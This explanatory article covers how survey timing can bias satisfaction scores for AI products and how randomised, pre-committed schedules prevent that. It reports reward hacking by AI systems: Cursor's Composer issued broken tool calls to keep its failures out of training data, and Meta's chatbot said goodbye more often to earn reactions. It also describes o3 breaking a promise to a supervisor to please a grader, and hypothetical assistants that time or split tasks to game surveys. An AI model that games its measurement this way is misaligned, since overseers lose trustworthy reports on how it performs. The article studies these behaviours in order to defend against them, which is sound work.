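# Randomised and pre-committed survey schedules as a safeguard against timing manipulation

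## How can choosing when to ask distort a satisfaction score?

A satisfaction survey in an AI product is usually a single question asked during or just after use, such as a thumbs up or down for a chatbot's reply, a star rating for an app, or a yes or no about the last video. The company turns the answers into a score, most often the share of favourable ones, and tracks it from week to week. Only a small fraction of interactions include a survey. *Timing manipulation* means raising the score by influencing when, or after which interactions, the survey appears. Randomised and pre-committed survey schedules are meant to prevent this by taking that choice away from any person or software that gains from a high score.

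The *trigger rule* is the written condition for showing a survey after an interaction, and the *scheduler* is the component that applies the rule and makes any random draws. Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, has a simple version of both. Anthropic's documentation page *Data usage* describes a prompt that reads "How is Claude doing this session?" and a setting that fixes its frequency as a probability between 0 and 1. Anthropic treats the answers as a plain measure of product satisfaction and rules out training its models on them.

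Other companies rely more heavily on such scores. In *From customer survey feedback to software improvements*, Bertram, Hollender and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at SAP, the German maker of business software, set out a procedure for large software firms. Among other things, they measure the percentage of respondents who tick "Satisfied" or "Very satisfied". The survey might pop up after five minutes' work or when the user completes a task. They advise each product team to set a target for the score and decide what to do if the product misses it. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products suggests also using the answers to decide about deployment and to train the system. It lists a sampling strategy that biases the data as a common pitfall.

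### When the answers train the system

A distorted satisfaction score matters more when it is used to train the system it measures, because the system then changes in response to it. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, trains its recommendation system on survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question at the bottom of the playing video, "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the options Satisfied, Dissatisfied and Uncertain. It appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those prompts get a click, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. As answers come in, the training process continuously pairs a video that got a better answer with one that got a worse answer, and adjusts the ranking model (the software that picks what to show next)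 to put the first above the second.

The company then used the same questionnaire to help evaluate the result. In a seven-day test on live traffic in two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.929% and 0.531% compared with the existing model, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.652% and 1.129%. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, a later paper from the company, Shao, He and colleagues (2026) train a ranking model on behaviour such as clicks and watch time instead of questionnaire answers, but still use those answers to check whether the model has come closer to what users really feel.

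The question appears only after the viewer has watched seven seconds of the video or half its length. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that answers would reflect a real viewing experience, which is sensible. But someone who swipes away from a one-minute video after three seconds never sees the question, and people who leave that early are probably less satisfied than those who stay. The ranking model also affects how long people watch; in the same test it raised watch time by about half a per cent. It therefore has some influence over who sees the question, and the answers are used to train and evaluate it. This is an inference from the rule; Li and colleagues neither test for such an effect nor report one.

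Facebook Reels instead shows its survey in a random share of viewing sessions each day, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). The survey is a single question about how well the video matches the viewer's interests. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, trains a small model on them, and uses that model's predictions in the ranking. Choosing sessions at random gives the ranking model much less influence over who sees the question. Some influence may remain, since Meta still wants to reduce bias in survey sampling and delivery.

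### Three routes to a better score

The most familiar way to distort a satisfaction score is to ask after good interactions, which is standard advice for app store ratings. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* tells developers to ask when users are "most likely to feel satisfaction", for instance when they have just finished a level or a task. Replit, whose platform lets people build apps with AI, recommends asking after a win or a new high score, and adds that timing matters more than frequency. This is good advice for a developer who wants high ratings, but it samples users when they are happiest, so the score is a poor guide to how well the app works.

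A company can also distort the score by not asking after bad interactions. Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* includes sample code that prompts a user only after four successful runs through a three-step process. Apple's stated reason is that experienced users give better feedback, which may well be true, but a user who always gets stuck at step two will never see the prompt. Some commercial tools go further and sort users by how satisfied they are. Alchemer's *Using Rating Prompts in your Mobile App* advertises a prompt that leads unsatisfied customers to talk to the company instead of going to the app store, which keeps their complaints out of the public rating. A missing prompt is also harder to notice than an extra one, because users don't complain about surveys they never received.

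In the remaining route, the system leaves the trigger rule alone and steers the interaction so that the survey appears at a favourable moment. Suppose an assistant's survey appears whenever a task closes, and a user wants two bugs in a program fixed, one trivial and one hard. The assistant could fix the trivial bug, declare that task finished, and collect its rating before starting on the hard one. A recommender could play something the user is known to like whenever a survey is due. The user answers honestly in both cases, and an auditor who read only the trigger rule would find nothing wrong.

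This distortion can happen without anyone intending it. If a product team tries ten rules for triggering a survey and keeps the one with the highest score, it may well choose the rule that happens to reach the happiest users. Training can have a similar effect. An update that improves the replies and an update that makes surveys reach contented users both raise the score, and an optimisation process that uses only the score will keep either. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI systems do learn to influence when people judge them.

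Prompting users for ratings can change a score a lot even when the product stays the same. In October 2021 Apple began asking users of its Podcasts app for ratings. MacRumors' *New Apple Podcasts Rating Prompt Artificially Boosts App Store Score* (2021) reports that the app's score rose from 1.8 stars to 4.7 with no major changes to the app. Engadget's *Apple Podcasts app ratings flip after the company starts prompting users* notes that many people thought they were rating the show they were listening to. The rise therefore reflects both a change in who answered and a misunderstanding of the question, and nobody has separated the two effects.

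### The size of the error

Give each interaction an *inclusion probability* p, the chance that it gets a survey, and a value Y, the satisfaction the user would report. Assume for now that everyone who sees the survey answers it (nonresponse adds an error of its own). Write E for the average over all interactions. The true mean is E[Y]. Each interaction enters the survey data in proportion to its p, so with many interactions the reported mean settles at E[pY] / E[p]. Subtracting the true mean gives

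reported mean − true mean = E[pY] / E[p] − E[Y] = Cov(p, Y) / E[p].

The covariance between an interaction's chance of being surveyed, p, and the user's satisfaction, Y, is Cov(p, Y) = E[pY] − E[p]E[Y]. It is positive when happier users are more likely to get a survey, which makes the score too high. It is zero when every interaction has the same chance of being surveyed, or when the chances differ for reasons unrelated to satisfaction, so unequal chances do not by themselves bias the score.

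*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives a version of the equation that replaces p with a record of whether each answer arrived (1 if it did, 0 if it didn't). This version holds exactly for any single dataset, however the data came about, because it only rearranges the two averages. It still requires the recorded answers to mean what they seem to mean, and the Podcasts ratings don't meet that condition.

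Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations, of which 600 satisfy the user and 400 do not. If Y = 1 for a satisfied user and Y = 0 for a dissatisfied one, the true mean is 60%. The scheduler surveys satisfied users with probability 0.10 and dissatisfied users with probability 0.02. On average, that yields 60 satisfied responses and 8 dissatisfied ones, so the score is 60/68, or 88%, which is 28 points too high. The formula gives the same error. E[p] is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.068, E[pY] is 0.06, and the covariance is 0.06 − 0.068 × 0.6 = 0.0192. Dividing 0.0192 by 0.068 gives 0.282.

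When satisfaction is recorded as yes or no, the odds in the reported score equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two inclusion probabilities. Here the true odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5, and the ratio is 5, so the reported odds are 7.5 to 1. Timing affects the score only through this ratio, so asking more often after good conversations can inflate the score just as much as asking less often after bad ones.

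| Chance of a survey after a good conversation, relative to a bad one | Reported score when the truth is 60% |
|---|---|
| Equal | 60% |
| 1.5 times | 69% |
| 2 times | 75% |
| 5 times | 88% |
| 10 times | 94% |

Watching the trend instead of the level only partly corrects for a steady bias. If true satisfaction falls from 60% to 50% while the ratio stays at 5, the score falls from 88% to 83%, so the decline looks half as large as it is. If the ratio rises to 10 over the same period, the score rises to 91% even though satisfaction fell.

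Small drifts also matter when the measured gains are small. Suppose 60% of the answers in Kuaishou's control group were "Satisfied". A relative gain of 0.929% would raise that to about 60.6%. The same rise would occur if nobody's satisfaction changed but the chance of hearing from a satisfied viewer, relative to other viewers, increased by 2.4%. Both groups in the test faced the same trigger rule, so most of the bias should cancel. Likes, follows and comments also rose, which makes a real improvement plausible, but the questionnaire figures alone are not enough to confirm it.

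### Why more answers do not help

The formula does not include the number of conversations. With 100,000 conversations instead of 1,000, the survey in the example would collect about 6,000 good answers and 800 bad ones, which is still 88% good. Surveying five times as often, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, also gives 88%.

A larger sample does shrink the margin of error that an analyst would print beside the score. With 68 answers, the usual 95% interval runs from about 81% to 96%. With 6,800, it runs from about 87.5% to 89%. Both intervals miss the true value, but the second looks much more trustworthy. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, shows that if the share of the population in the sample and the correlation between answering and opinion both stay fixed,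 the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. In the example, it grows from about 7 standard errors to about 72.

Even a small correlation can distort a score. Meng estimated that in a big survey before the 2016 US election, the correlation between taking part and saying one would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that level, an estimate from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, has the same average squared error as one from a true random sample of about 400. The corresponding correlation in the assistant example is about 0.16, roughly thirty times as strong. For a given correlation, the error grows as the sampled fraction shrinks, so surveys that cover few interactions are especially vulnerable. When one interaction in 10,000 yields an answer, as at Kuaishou, a correlation of 0.001 would shift a score near 60% by about five points.

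Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show the same thing with real ratings of AI replies. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored every reply they received from 1 to 100, so the true averages are known. Participants gave the replies they preferred 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. Kawano and colleagues then drew samples in which a preferred reply was about half as likely to be included as one of the others, and analysed them as if every reply had been equally likely. This over-represented the disliked replies, the reverse of the assistant example, so the estimates were too low. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the truth far less than 95% of the time. They also point out that an analyst who has only the ratings from such a sample cannot work out how the replies were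 selected, and so cannot check a correction.

The remedy has to come earlier, in how the survey reaches people. Random selection gives every interaction a known chance of being surveyed, whatever its outcome. Keeping the draw unpredictable prevents the system from behaving better only when a survey is due. Fixed rotation surveys users in an order set in advance, with a cool-off period before anyone is surveyed again. Stratification divides users or interactions into groups and draws a set number from each. An independent scheduler puts the decision to survey in a component that the scored system cannot influence. Commitment fixes the trigger rule, or the secret key behind the random draws, in advance so that outsiders can detect a later change. Holdout users are a randomly chosen group kept out of the surveys, the training on the answers, or the updated system, to provide a comparison for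 everyone else.

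## Do systems learn to influence when they are judged?

No company or researcher appears to have published a case of a deployed AI model learning to time a satisfaction survey. Several documented cases are similar. A coding assistant learned to keep its likely failures out of its training data. A chatbot trained on users' reactions began to say goodbye more often, because users tend to react when a chat ends. And some US agencies that run their own air pollution monitors collect less data when they expect dirty air.

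The lack of a published case is only weak evidence that the behaviour doesn't occur. An outsider would need records of every interaction, including those without a survey, to find it, and usually only the company has them. Inside the company, the first sign would be a rising score, which few people investigate. But the behaviour may also have had little chance to develop, because companies have described few products that train a model directly on prompted survey answers, as Kuaishou does.

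### Keeping failures out of the data

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. One of its models, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained Tab to hold back suggestions that programmers would probably reject. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned more. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

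0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the rise in the rate came from a fall in rejected suggestions. Cursor wanted this, since a bad suggestion interrupts the programmer. But a satisfaction score that rose because fewer bad interactions were surveyed would be misleading, since those interactions are just as bad without a survey.

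Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, learned a similar unwanted behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training process that puts a version of the model in front of users, turns their responses into rewards, and can release an updated version every five hours. Composer works on a project by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward.

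The incentive is the same as Tab's. If success earns 1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so a broken call, which earns 0, is the better choice. Training discards examples with broken calls but could still reinforce them indirectly. One plausible explanation is that each penalised attempt makes valid calls less likely in similar situations. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but this pressure could produce them without the model planning them.

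Broken calls were less likely than successful ones to enter the data, and Cursor fixed this by keeping them as negative examples. The same positive covariance between success and being recorded inflates a satisfaction score.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it asked clarifying questions instead. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, another question earned more reward than a risky edit however rarely Composer edited. Without intervention, its editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. This case is closer to timing manipulation than the broken calls are, because asking a question delays the point at which there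 is work to judge.

Jackson and colleagues are fairly optimistic, arguing that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving, and that each attempted cheat in effect becomes a bug report. The editing case gives them some support. The broken calls show the argument's limit, since users' displeasure can correct a model only if it reaches the training data, and this trick kept it out. Jackson and colleagues also report that the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. If that measure covers only the edits Composer chose to make, skipping risky ones would raise it too.

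### Bringing the goodbye forward

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold on a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of the chatbot to get more hearts. They chose hearts partly because users who left more on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They also noticed that users often leave a heart as a warm way to end a conversation.

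They first trained a small model on a million past replies to predict the chance that a reply would receive a heart. They then used its predictions as part of the reward for training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

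| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The 28% increase raised the rate from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, which is small in absolute terms but very unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval for the increase is about 19% to 37%). Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day.

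Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on any reply, but they tend to do so at a friendly ending. The chatbot can therefore earn more hearts by giving better replies or by ending the conversation sooner. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The prediction model learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to say them. The chatbot thus created more of the moments at which users like to react, even though Meta had not changed when they could.

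Farewells probably explain only a small part of the increase. If messages containing "bye" were still twice as likely to get a reaction, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would lift the overall reaction rate by about 2%, far short of the 28% increase. Counting only "bye" misses other ways of ending a chat, such as not asking a follow-up question, so timing could have contributed more. Han and colleagues believe the training mainly made the chatbot's tone more cheerful, which some users may simply have liked.

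Hearts also differ from survey responses because users leave them unprompted. A survey that appears at the end of a task gives the system more direct control over when it is judged. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps), asks for a rating out of five stars each time it stops work, as Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) describe in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*. They wanted each rating to concern a specific, just-finished task and to match "the agent's own sense of task completion". This is a reasonable way to get focused answers, but it means the agent's behaviour determines when it is judged, as with the assistant that fixes the trivial bug first.

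Chen and colleagues report no such behaviour. They used the ratings to compare agent designs and to train a model that predicts missing ratings, but they do not describe training the agent on them. Because users rated only about 5% of interactions, the researchers also compared rated sessions with unrated ones on 15 features. Rated sessions contained noticeably more user messages, and the other differences were small. This comparison is a useful check on who answers, but it would not reveal an agent that picked convenient stopping points, because a rating request follows every stop, whether or not the user responds.

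### Does training teach models to please their grader?

The Cursor and Meta models may have had no representation of being judged. Training could have reinforced habits that happened to earn reward. A model that acts on its beliefs about what earns reward would be harder to guard against, because it could change its behaviour as soon as it learned how a survey worked.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents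 swapped the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, in line with what each was told the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader are driving the behaviour.

In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations using harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence also grew, on average, over training in these evaluations, while the way the model resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little.

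So RL can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. In a related experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. If that carries over to other systems, leaving loopholes like Composer's open could do damage beyond the loophole itself. However, the experiments involved no user surveys, and the models could not influence when they were judged. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested, and the o3 versions were training checkpoints, not the product that OpenAI released.

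### Pollution monitors that stop on bad days

The closest parallel backed by statistical evidence of an organisation choosing when to be measured comes from public agencies. Under the US Clean Air Act, state governments measure their own air quality, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the results to decide whether each county meets national standards. Counties that fail face expensive requirements to cut emissions. A monitor may typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA ignores the missing days. In many states, the agency that measures air quality also forecasts pollution, so it knows when a high-pollution day is coming.

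Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for agencies that took advantage of this. They began with a suspicious gap in the data from a monitor on the roof of the Jersey City Firehouse. In September 2013, a politically motivated lane closure jammed traffic near the George Washington Bridge, between New Jersey and New York, for five days. The monitor, which was nearby, recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment malfunction.

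A single gap proves little, so Mu and colleagues examined 21 pollution alerts that Jersey City issued between 2007 and 2014. For each alert they noted whether the monitor had produced data on each day from 30 days before to 30 days after. They then calculated

T is the share of days with data in the period from 3 days before an alert to 3 days after it, minus the share of days with data in the periods 11 to 30 days before or after the alert.

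The monitor produced data on 88% of the more distant days. On the alert day and the day before, the share was 28.6 percentage points lower, or about a third. T was −10.1 percentage points.

A standard significance test could be unreliable with so few alerts, so Mu and colleagues used a randomisation test. They picked 21 false alert dates at random, none within a month of a real alert, and calculated T again. They repeated this 5,000 times to see how large a difference could arise if alerts were unrelated to the gaps. Only 1.4% of the false sets gave a difference as far from zero as the real one.

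They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. If no monitor's operation depended on alerts, the test would still flag about 68 of them by chance at the usual 5% threshold. It flagged about 159 (11.7%), and the excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors, although the test did not use location. In the Phoenix area, it flagged 23 of 86. Flagged monitors were also more common in counties that were failing the national standards, where an agency has the most to gain. Perhaps two in five of the flags could be due to chance, so the clusters are better evidence than any single flagged monitor.

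Mu and colleagues took their findings to EPA officials, who suggested that agencies might have an innocent reason for taking monitors offline, namely maintenance to prepare them for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that this does not fit the data, because any such maintenance made the monitors miss the peaks it was supposed to prepare them for. However, this does not rule out that agencies did maintenance that defeated its purpose. Mu and colleagues also considered whether bad weather might both stop the equipment and trigger alerts, but models given detailed weather data could not predict the missing days.

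Mu and colleagues also have evidence that does not rely on alerts. Where there were other monitors within 20 miles, they used those readings to estimate fine-particle pollution on the missing days. At flagged monitors, the missing days tended to be dirtier than the recorded ones, and about 23% would have exceeded the level of the annual standard. Unflagged monitors showed no such difference. As they point out, gaps that coincide with dirty air make the reported average too low, whatever caused the gaps.

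A company could run a similar test on its survey records. It would choose a warning sign that appears before the scheduler decides whether to ask, such as a crash or a repeated request, and check whether surveys are rarer after it. Shuffling the warning signs among comparable interactions would show how large a difference chance could produce. The company would need records of interactions that received no survey. The test would miss behaviour like the early goodbyes, where the system changes the conversation itself. Polluters can similarly change their behaviour when they know the monitoring timetable. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found worse air on days when no monitoring was due.

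Agencies can also improve a result by measuring more. US drinking-water rules required regular tests for coliforms, bacteria whose presence can signal contamination. Until March 2016, according to the text of the regulation reproduced by J. J. Keller (2024), a water system that collected at least 40 samples a month complied if no more than 5% of them tested positive. A system with 3 positives in 40 samples (7.5%) would exceed the limit. If it took another 20 samples and all were clean, it would have 3 positives in 60 (5%) and would comply without any change in its water quality.

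In *Sampling out*, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) studied monthly records from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003 and found evidence that systems took extra samples to avoid violations. The systems most likely to escape a violation this way were also the most likely to take extra samples, and without those samples there would have been significantly more violations. Extra testing normally looks like diligence, so it is harder to question than a monitor that has stopped reporting. Similarly, sending extra surveys after good conversations raises a satisfaction score.

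## Why does random selection remove the bias?

The error in a satisfaction score is Cov(p, Y) / E[p], where p is an interaction's chance of getting a survey and Y is the satisfaction the user would report. If the scheduler gives every interaction the same chance c, whatever happens in it, then

Cov(p, Y) = E[cY] − E[c]E[Y] = cE[Y] − cE[Y] = 0.

Random selection makes the surveyed mean correct on average, before any nonresponse. It works even if nobody knows what makes users happy or which interactions a system would leave out of the survey if it could choose.

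In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 conversations satisfied the user, and a scheduler that favoured them produced a score of 88%. Surveying conversations at random at a flat rate of 5% yields, on average, 30 satisfied answers and 20 dissatisfied ones, so the score centres on the true 60%. A single sample will rarely give exactly 60%. It might contain 33 satisfied answers and 17 dissatisfied ones, for a score of 66%, and an error of 7 points is typical with about 50 answers. The biased scheduler's score was 28 points too high, even though it collected 68 answers.

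Random selection makes the correlation between getting a survey and feeling satisfied zero on average, though chance still leaves a small correlation in any one sample. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, restate a theorem by Meng that its typical size is about 1/√N, where N is the number of conversations. That is about 0.03 for 1,000 conversations and 0.003 for 100,000. The biased scheduler's correlation was about 0.16 and would stay there however many conversations took place.

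Meng's formula for the error shows why this matters:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation, f is the fraction of interactions with an answer, σ is the standard deviation of Y, and n = fN is the number of answers. Replacing ρ with 1/√N gives σ√((1 − f)/n), the textbook standard error. In *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018), independent draws at a single rate likewise lead to classical sampling theory, while a design with a nonzero expected correlation produces selection bias.

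Kawano and colleagues also give a rule for how many random answers a biased sample is worth, roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². For the biased scheduler, f is 0.068, and its 68 answers are worth about three random ones. Even 6,800 answers from 100,000 conversations would be worth no more.

### Unequal but known chances

A company may have good reasons to survey some conversations more often than others. If one conversation in fifty is about billing, surveying 5% of all conversations will collect few answers about billing, so the company might survey 50% of the billing conversations instead. A plain average of the answers would then give billing too much weight. An analyst can correct this if the scheduler recorded p, each conversation's chance of being surveyed. The method, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, counts each answer Y 1/p times, so an answer from a conversation with a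 1 in 20 chance represents 20 conversations. The sum of Y/p over the surveyed conversations estimates the total of Y over all conversations, surveyed or not.

This would rescue even the biased survey, if its scheduler had logged its two rates, 0.10 for satisfied users and 0.02 for dissatisfied ones. (A real scheduler cannot see satisfaction and would have to go by some sign of it, such as a crash.) The 60 satisfied answers count ten times each, and the 8 dissatisfied ones fifty times each:

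60 / 0.10 = 600 and 8 / 0.02 = 400.

The score is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The weighting removes the bias because each interaction's chance of selection, p, multiplied by its weight, 1/p, equals 1, and a constant has zero covariance with any variable.

To turn the estimated total into an average, the analyst can divide by the actual number of interactions or, following Hájek, by the sum of the weights. The second is usually safer when each interaction has its own independent draw. Suppose a flat 5% rate applied to 1,000 interactions happens to produce 60 surveys instead of the expected 50, and 36 of the answers are "satisfied". Each answer has a weight of 20, so dividing by the actual number of interactions gives 36 × 20 / 1,000 = 72%, which is higher only because of the extra surveys. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 36 × 20 / (60 × 20) = 60%.

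An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value in any one draw. Penn State's online course *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives an example of three farms that together produce 42 units of wheat. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate ranges from 17 to 55 depending on the farms drawn, although the average over all possible draws is exactly 42.

Every conversation must also have a chance above zero of being surveyed, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero, not 1. If 100 of the 1,000 conversations can never trigger a survey, and 60% of the other 900 satisfied the user, overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 54% to 64%. More answers from the 900 will not narrow that range. Kuaishou viewers who swipe away before the question can appear also have no chance of being surveyed.

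Very small selection chances are also a problem because they make the estimate less precise. In the corrected survey above, the standard error is about 9 points, compared with 6 for a flat rate that yields the same 68 answers. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the dissatisfied users, because each of their answers counts fifty times. If their rate fell to 0.002, the expected number of dissatisfied answers would be below one. About 45% of the time there would be none, and the score would then be 100%.

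Zong, Zhu and Zou (2019), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling*, propose a compromise in which the weights are calculated as if the smallest selection chances were larger. In one simulation, a third of 3,000 units had a chance of only 0.001. Weighting them as though it were 0.08 cut the variance from 0.1187 to 0.0029 and the average squared error by 37%. Nearly all the remaining error was bias, because those units now contributed almost nothing to the estimate. Zong and colleagues chose that threshold as an illustration, and the rule they recommend is more cautious. This compromise can be good in an ordinary survey but is a poor one when the aim is to prevent manipulation, because the interactions with tiny chances may be the ones that would lower the score. It is better to raise the chances themselves before the draw, for instance by giving every interaction at least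 1%.

### Sampling moments instead of interactions

Some AI products have no obvious unit to sample. A coding agent may work for hours in a single session, and the company may want to know what share of that time the user is content. The equivalent of a flat rate is then a Poisson process, in which a survey is equally likely in every short interval of the same length, regardless of when the last one appeared. The gaps between surveys follow an exponential distribution.

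Wolff (1982), in *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages*, proved that, over the long run, the share of such surveys that arrive while a system is in a given state approaches the share of time the system spends in that state. The proof begins much like the flat-rate argument. If surveys arrive at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of one in a short interval of h hours is about λh, whether the user is content or stuck. The expected number that arrive while the user is content is therefore λ times the expected number of content hours. In a ten-hour session with six content hours and four stuck ones, at an average of one survey every two hours, the expected numbers are three in the content hours and two in the stuck ones, or 60% content again. The difference between the actual count in the content hours and λ times those hours behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and it shrinks towards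 zero when divided by the total time.

Apart from technicalities, the theorem needs one condition, which Wolff calls lack of anticipation. At every moment, what the system has done so far must be independent of when later surveys will arrive. A survey may still affect what happens after it, for instance by annoying the user. The theorem concerns the system's state just before each survey appears.

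A system that can predict the draw violates this condition. Suppose an assistant can identify in advance which 5% of conversations will be surveyed and puts more effort into them, so that 80% of those users are satisfied, against 60% of the rest. The survey score is 80%, but true satisfaction is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 60% = 61%. The flat-rate argument fails here because it treats each Y as fixed, while the draw changed Y. Cov(p, Y) looks like zero only because every conversation had the same chance of a survey. In general, when a fraction p of interactions is surveyed, the error is (1 − p) times the difference in satisfaction between the surveyed interactions and the rest.

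Examining the survey times alone would not reveal that the schedule had leaked. In an example from Wolff, jobs pass through two queues in sequence, and each job takes as long at the second as it did at the first. Jobs reach the second queue as a Poisson process, yet the theorem fails, at least in light traffic, because the second queue's past helps predict the next arrival. Likewise, a survey schedule can look random to an auditor while the assistant has a copy of it. *Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998), a guide to measuring internet traffic, recommends testing whether the gaps between measurements are exponentially distributed. This is a sensible check on the random number generator, but it would not detect a leak.

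Survey times need not follow a Poisson process for the average to be unbiased. *On Arrivals That See Time Averages* replaces Wolff's condition with a broader one that other processes can also meet, which is that the rate at which observations arrive must never depend on the system's present state. This is the continuous-time version of zero covariance. *The Role of PASTA in Network Measurement* (Baccelli, Machiraju and colleagues, 2006) showed that many other schedules are unbiased if the measurements are independent of the system and do not disturb it. Some also have lower variance than Poisson schedules, in which two measurements can fall close together and give nearly the same information.

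Baccelli and colleagues also warn that when measurements disturb the system, Poisson sampling accurately describes the disturbed system, which may not be the one of interest. If frequent surveys irritate users, a Poisson schedule will give a good estimate of how those irritated users feel about the product. Sending fewer surveys reduces the problem.

### When to make the draw

The scheduler can make its draw before an interaction begins, when it ends, or after a random delay. The timing of the draw affects what the system can find out and what it can still influence.

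*HaTS*, by Müller and Sedley, describes the Happiness Tracking Surveys that Google has used in dozens of its products. Google randomly divides a product's whole user base in advance into groups, one for each week of the year, and invites each group in its week. Nothing that happens during a visit can change who is in the group. The invitation is visible when the page loads, so its timing does not depend on a judgment that a task has ended, although the product can still influence whether people visit at all that week.

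An early draw also leaves a record of whom the company meant to ask. If the scheduler picks 50 conversations and only 41 surveys appear, someone can investigate the missing nine. But the result of the draw then exists while the assistant is still working. If the assistant can read it, for example in a user profile, it can give the selected users special treatment. A survey about a particular conversation also still has to wait for that conversation to end, and the assistant may be able to delay the ending.

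If the random number is drawn only after an interaction ends, nobody can know during the interaction whether a survey will follow. Paxson calls a fixed chance per event "geometric sampling" and considers it as unpredictable as Poisson sampling. Anthropic lets Claude Code users set a survey rate, which is also a fixed chance. *Telemetry / Misc*, an unofficial copy of the settings reference, describes the rate as the probability that the survey appears "when eligible" and gives 0.05 as an example. The definition of an eligible moment therefore matters as much as the rate.

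Suppose an assistant learns to split each task that is going well into two and leaves the bad ones whole. The 600 good tasks now have 1,200 endings, while the 400 bad ones still have 400. Surveying 5% of endings at random yields 60 satisfied answers and 20 dissatisfied ones, so the score is 75%, even though the draw was fair and the assistant could not predict it. An assistant could also keep a failing task open by asking one more question each time until the user gives up. That task never ends, so it is never surveyed. To prevent both, the company needs to define the end by something the assistant does not control, such as midnight, with one draw per user per day.

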